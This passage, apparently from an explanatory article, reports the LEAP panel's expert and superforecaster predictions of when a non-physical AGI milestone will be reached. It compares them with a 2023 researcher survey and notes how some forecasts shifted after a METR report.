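- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
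- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree at some point this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it won't, the overall probability by 2050 is only about 40%, and it passes 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

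Strictly, answering the question also means predicting the panel's future opinion. The institute had used a question of this type in LEAP's first wave, when it asked people to predict how fellow panellists would later describe the pace of AI progress. It reported the answers as probabilities of different scenarios, then corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

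The LEAP panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task, including physical ones, by 2047. LEAP's milestone is easier as defined, yet its forecast date is later. The difference could come from who was asked, how the questions were worded or how the answers were combined.

The LEAP forecast also came before METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects reactions from people who moved their forecasts earlier after the report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained sceptical.
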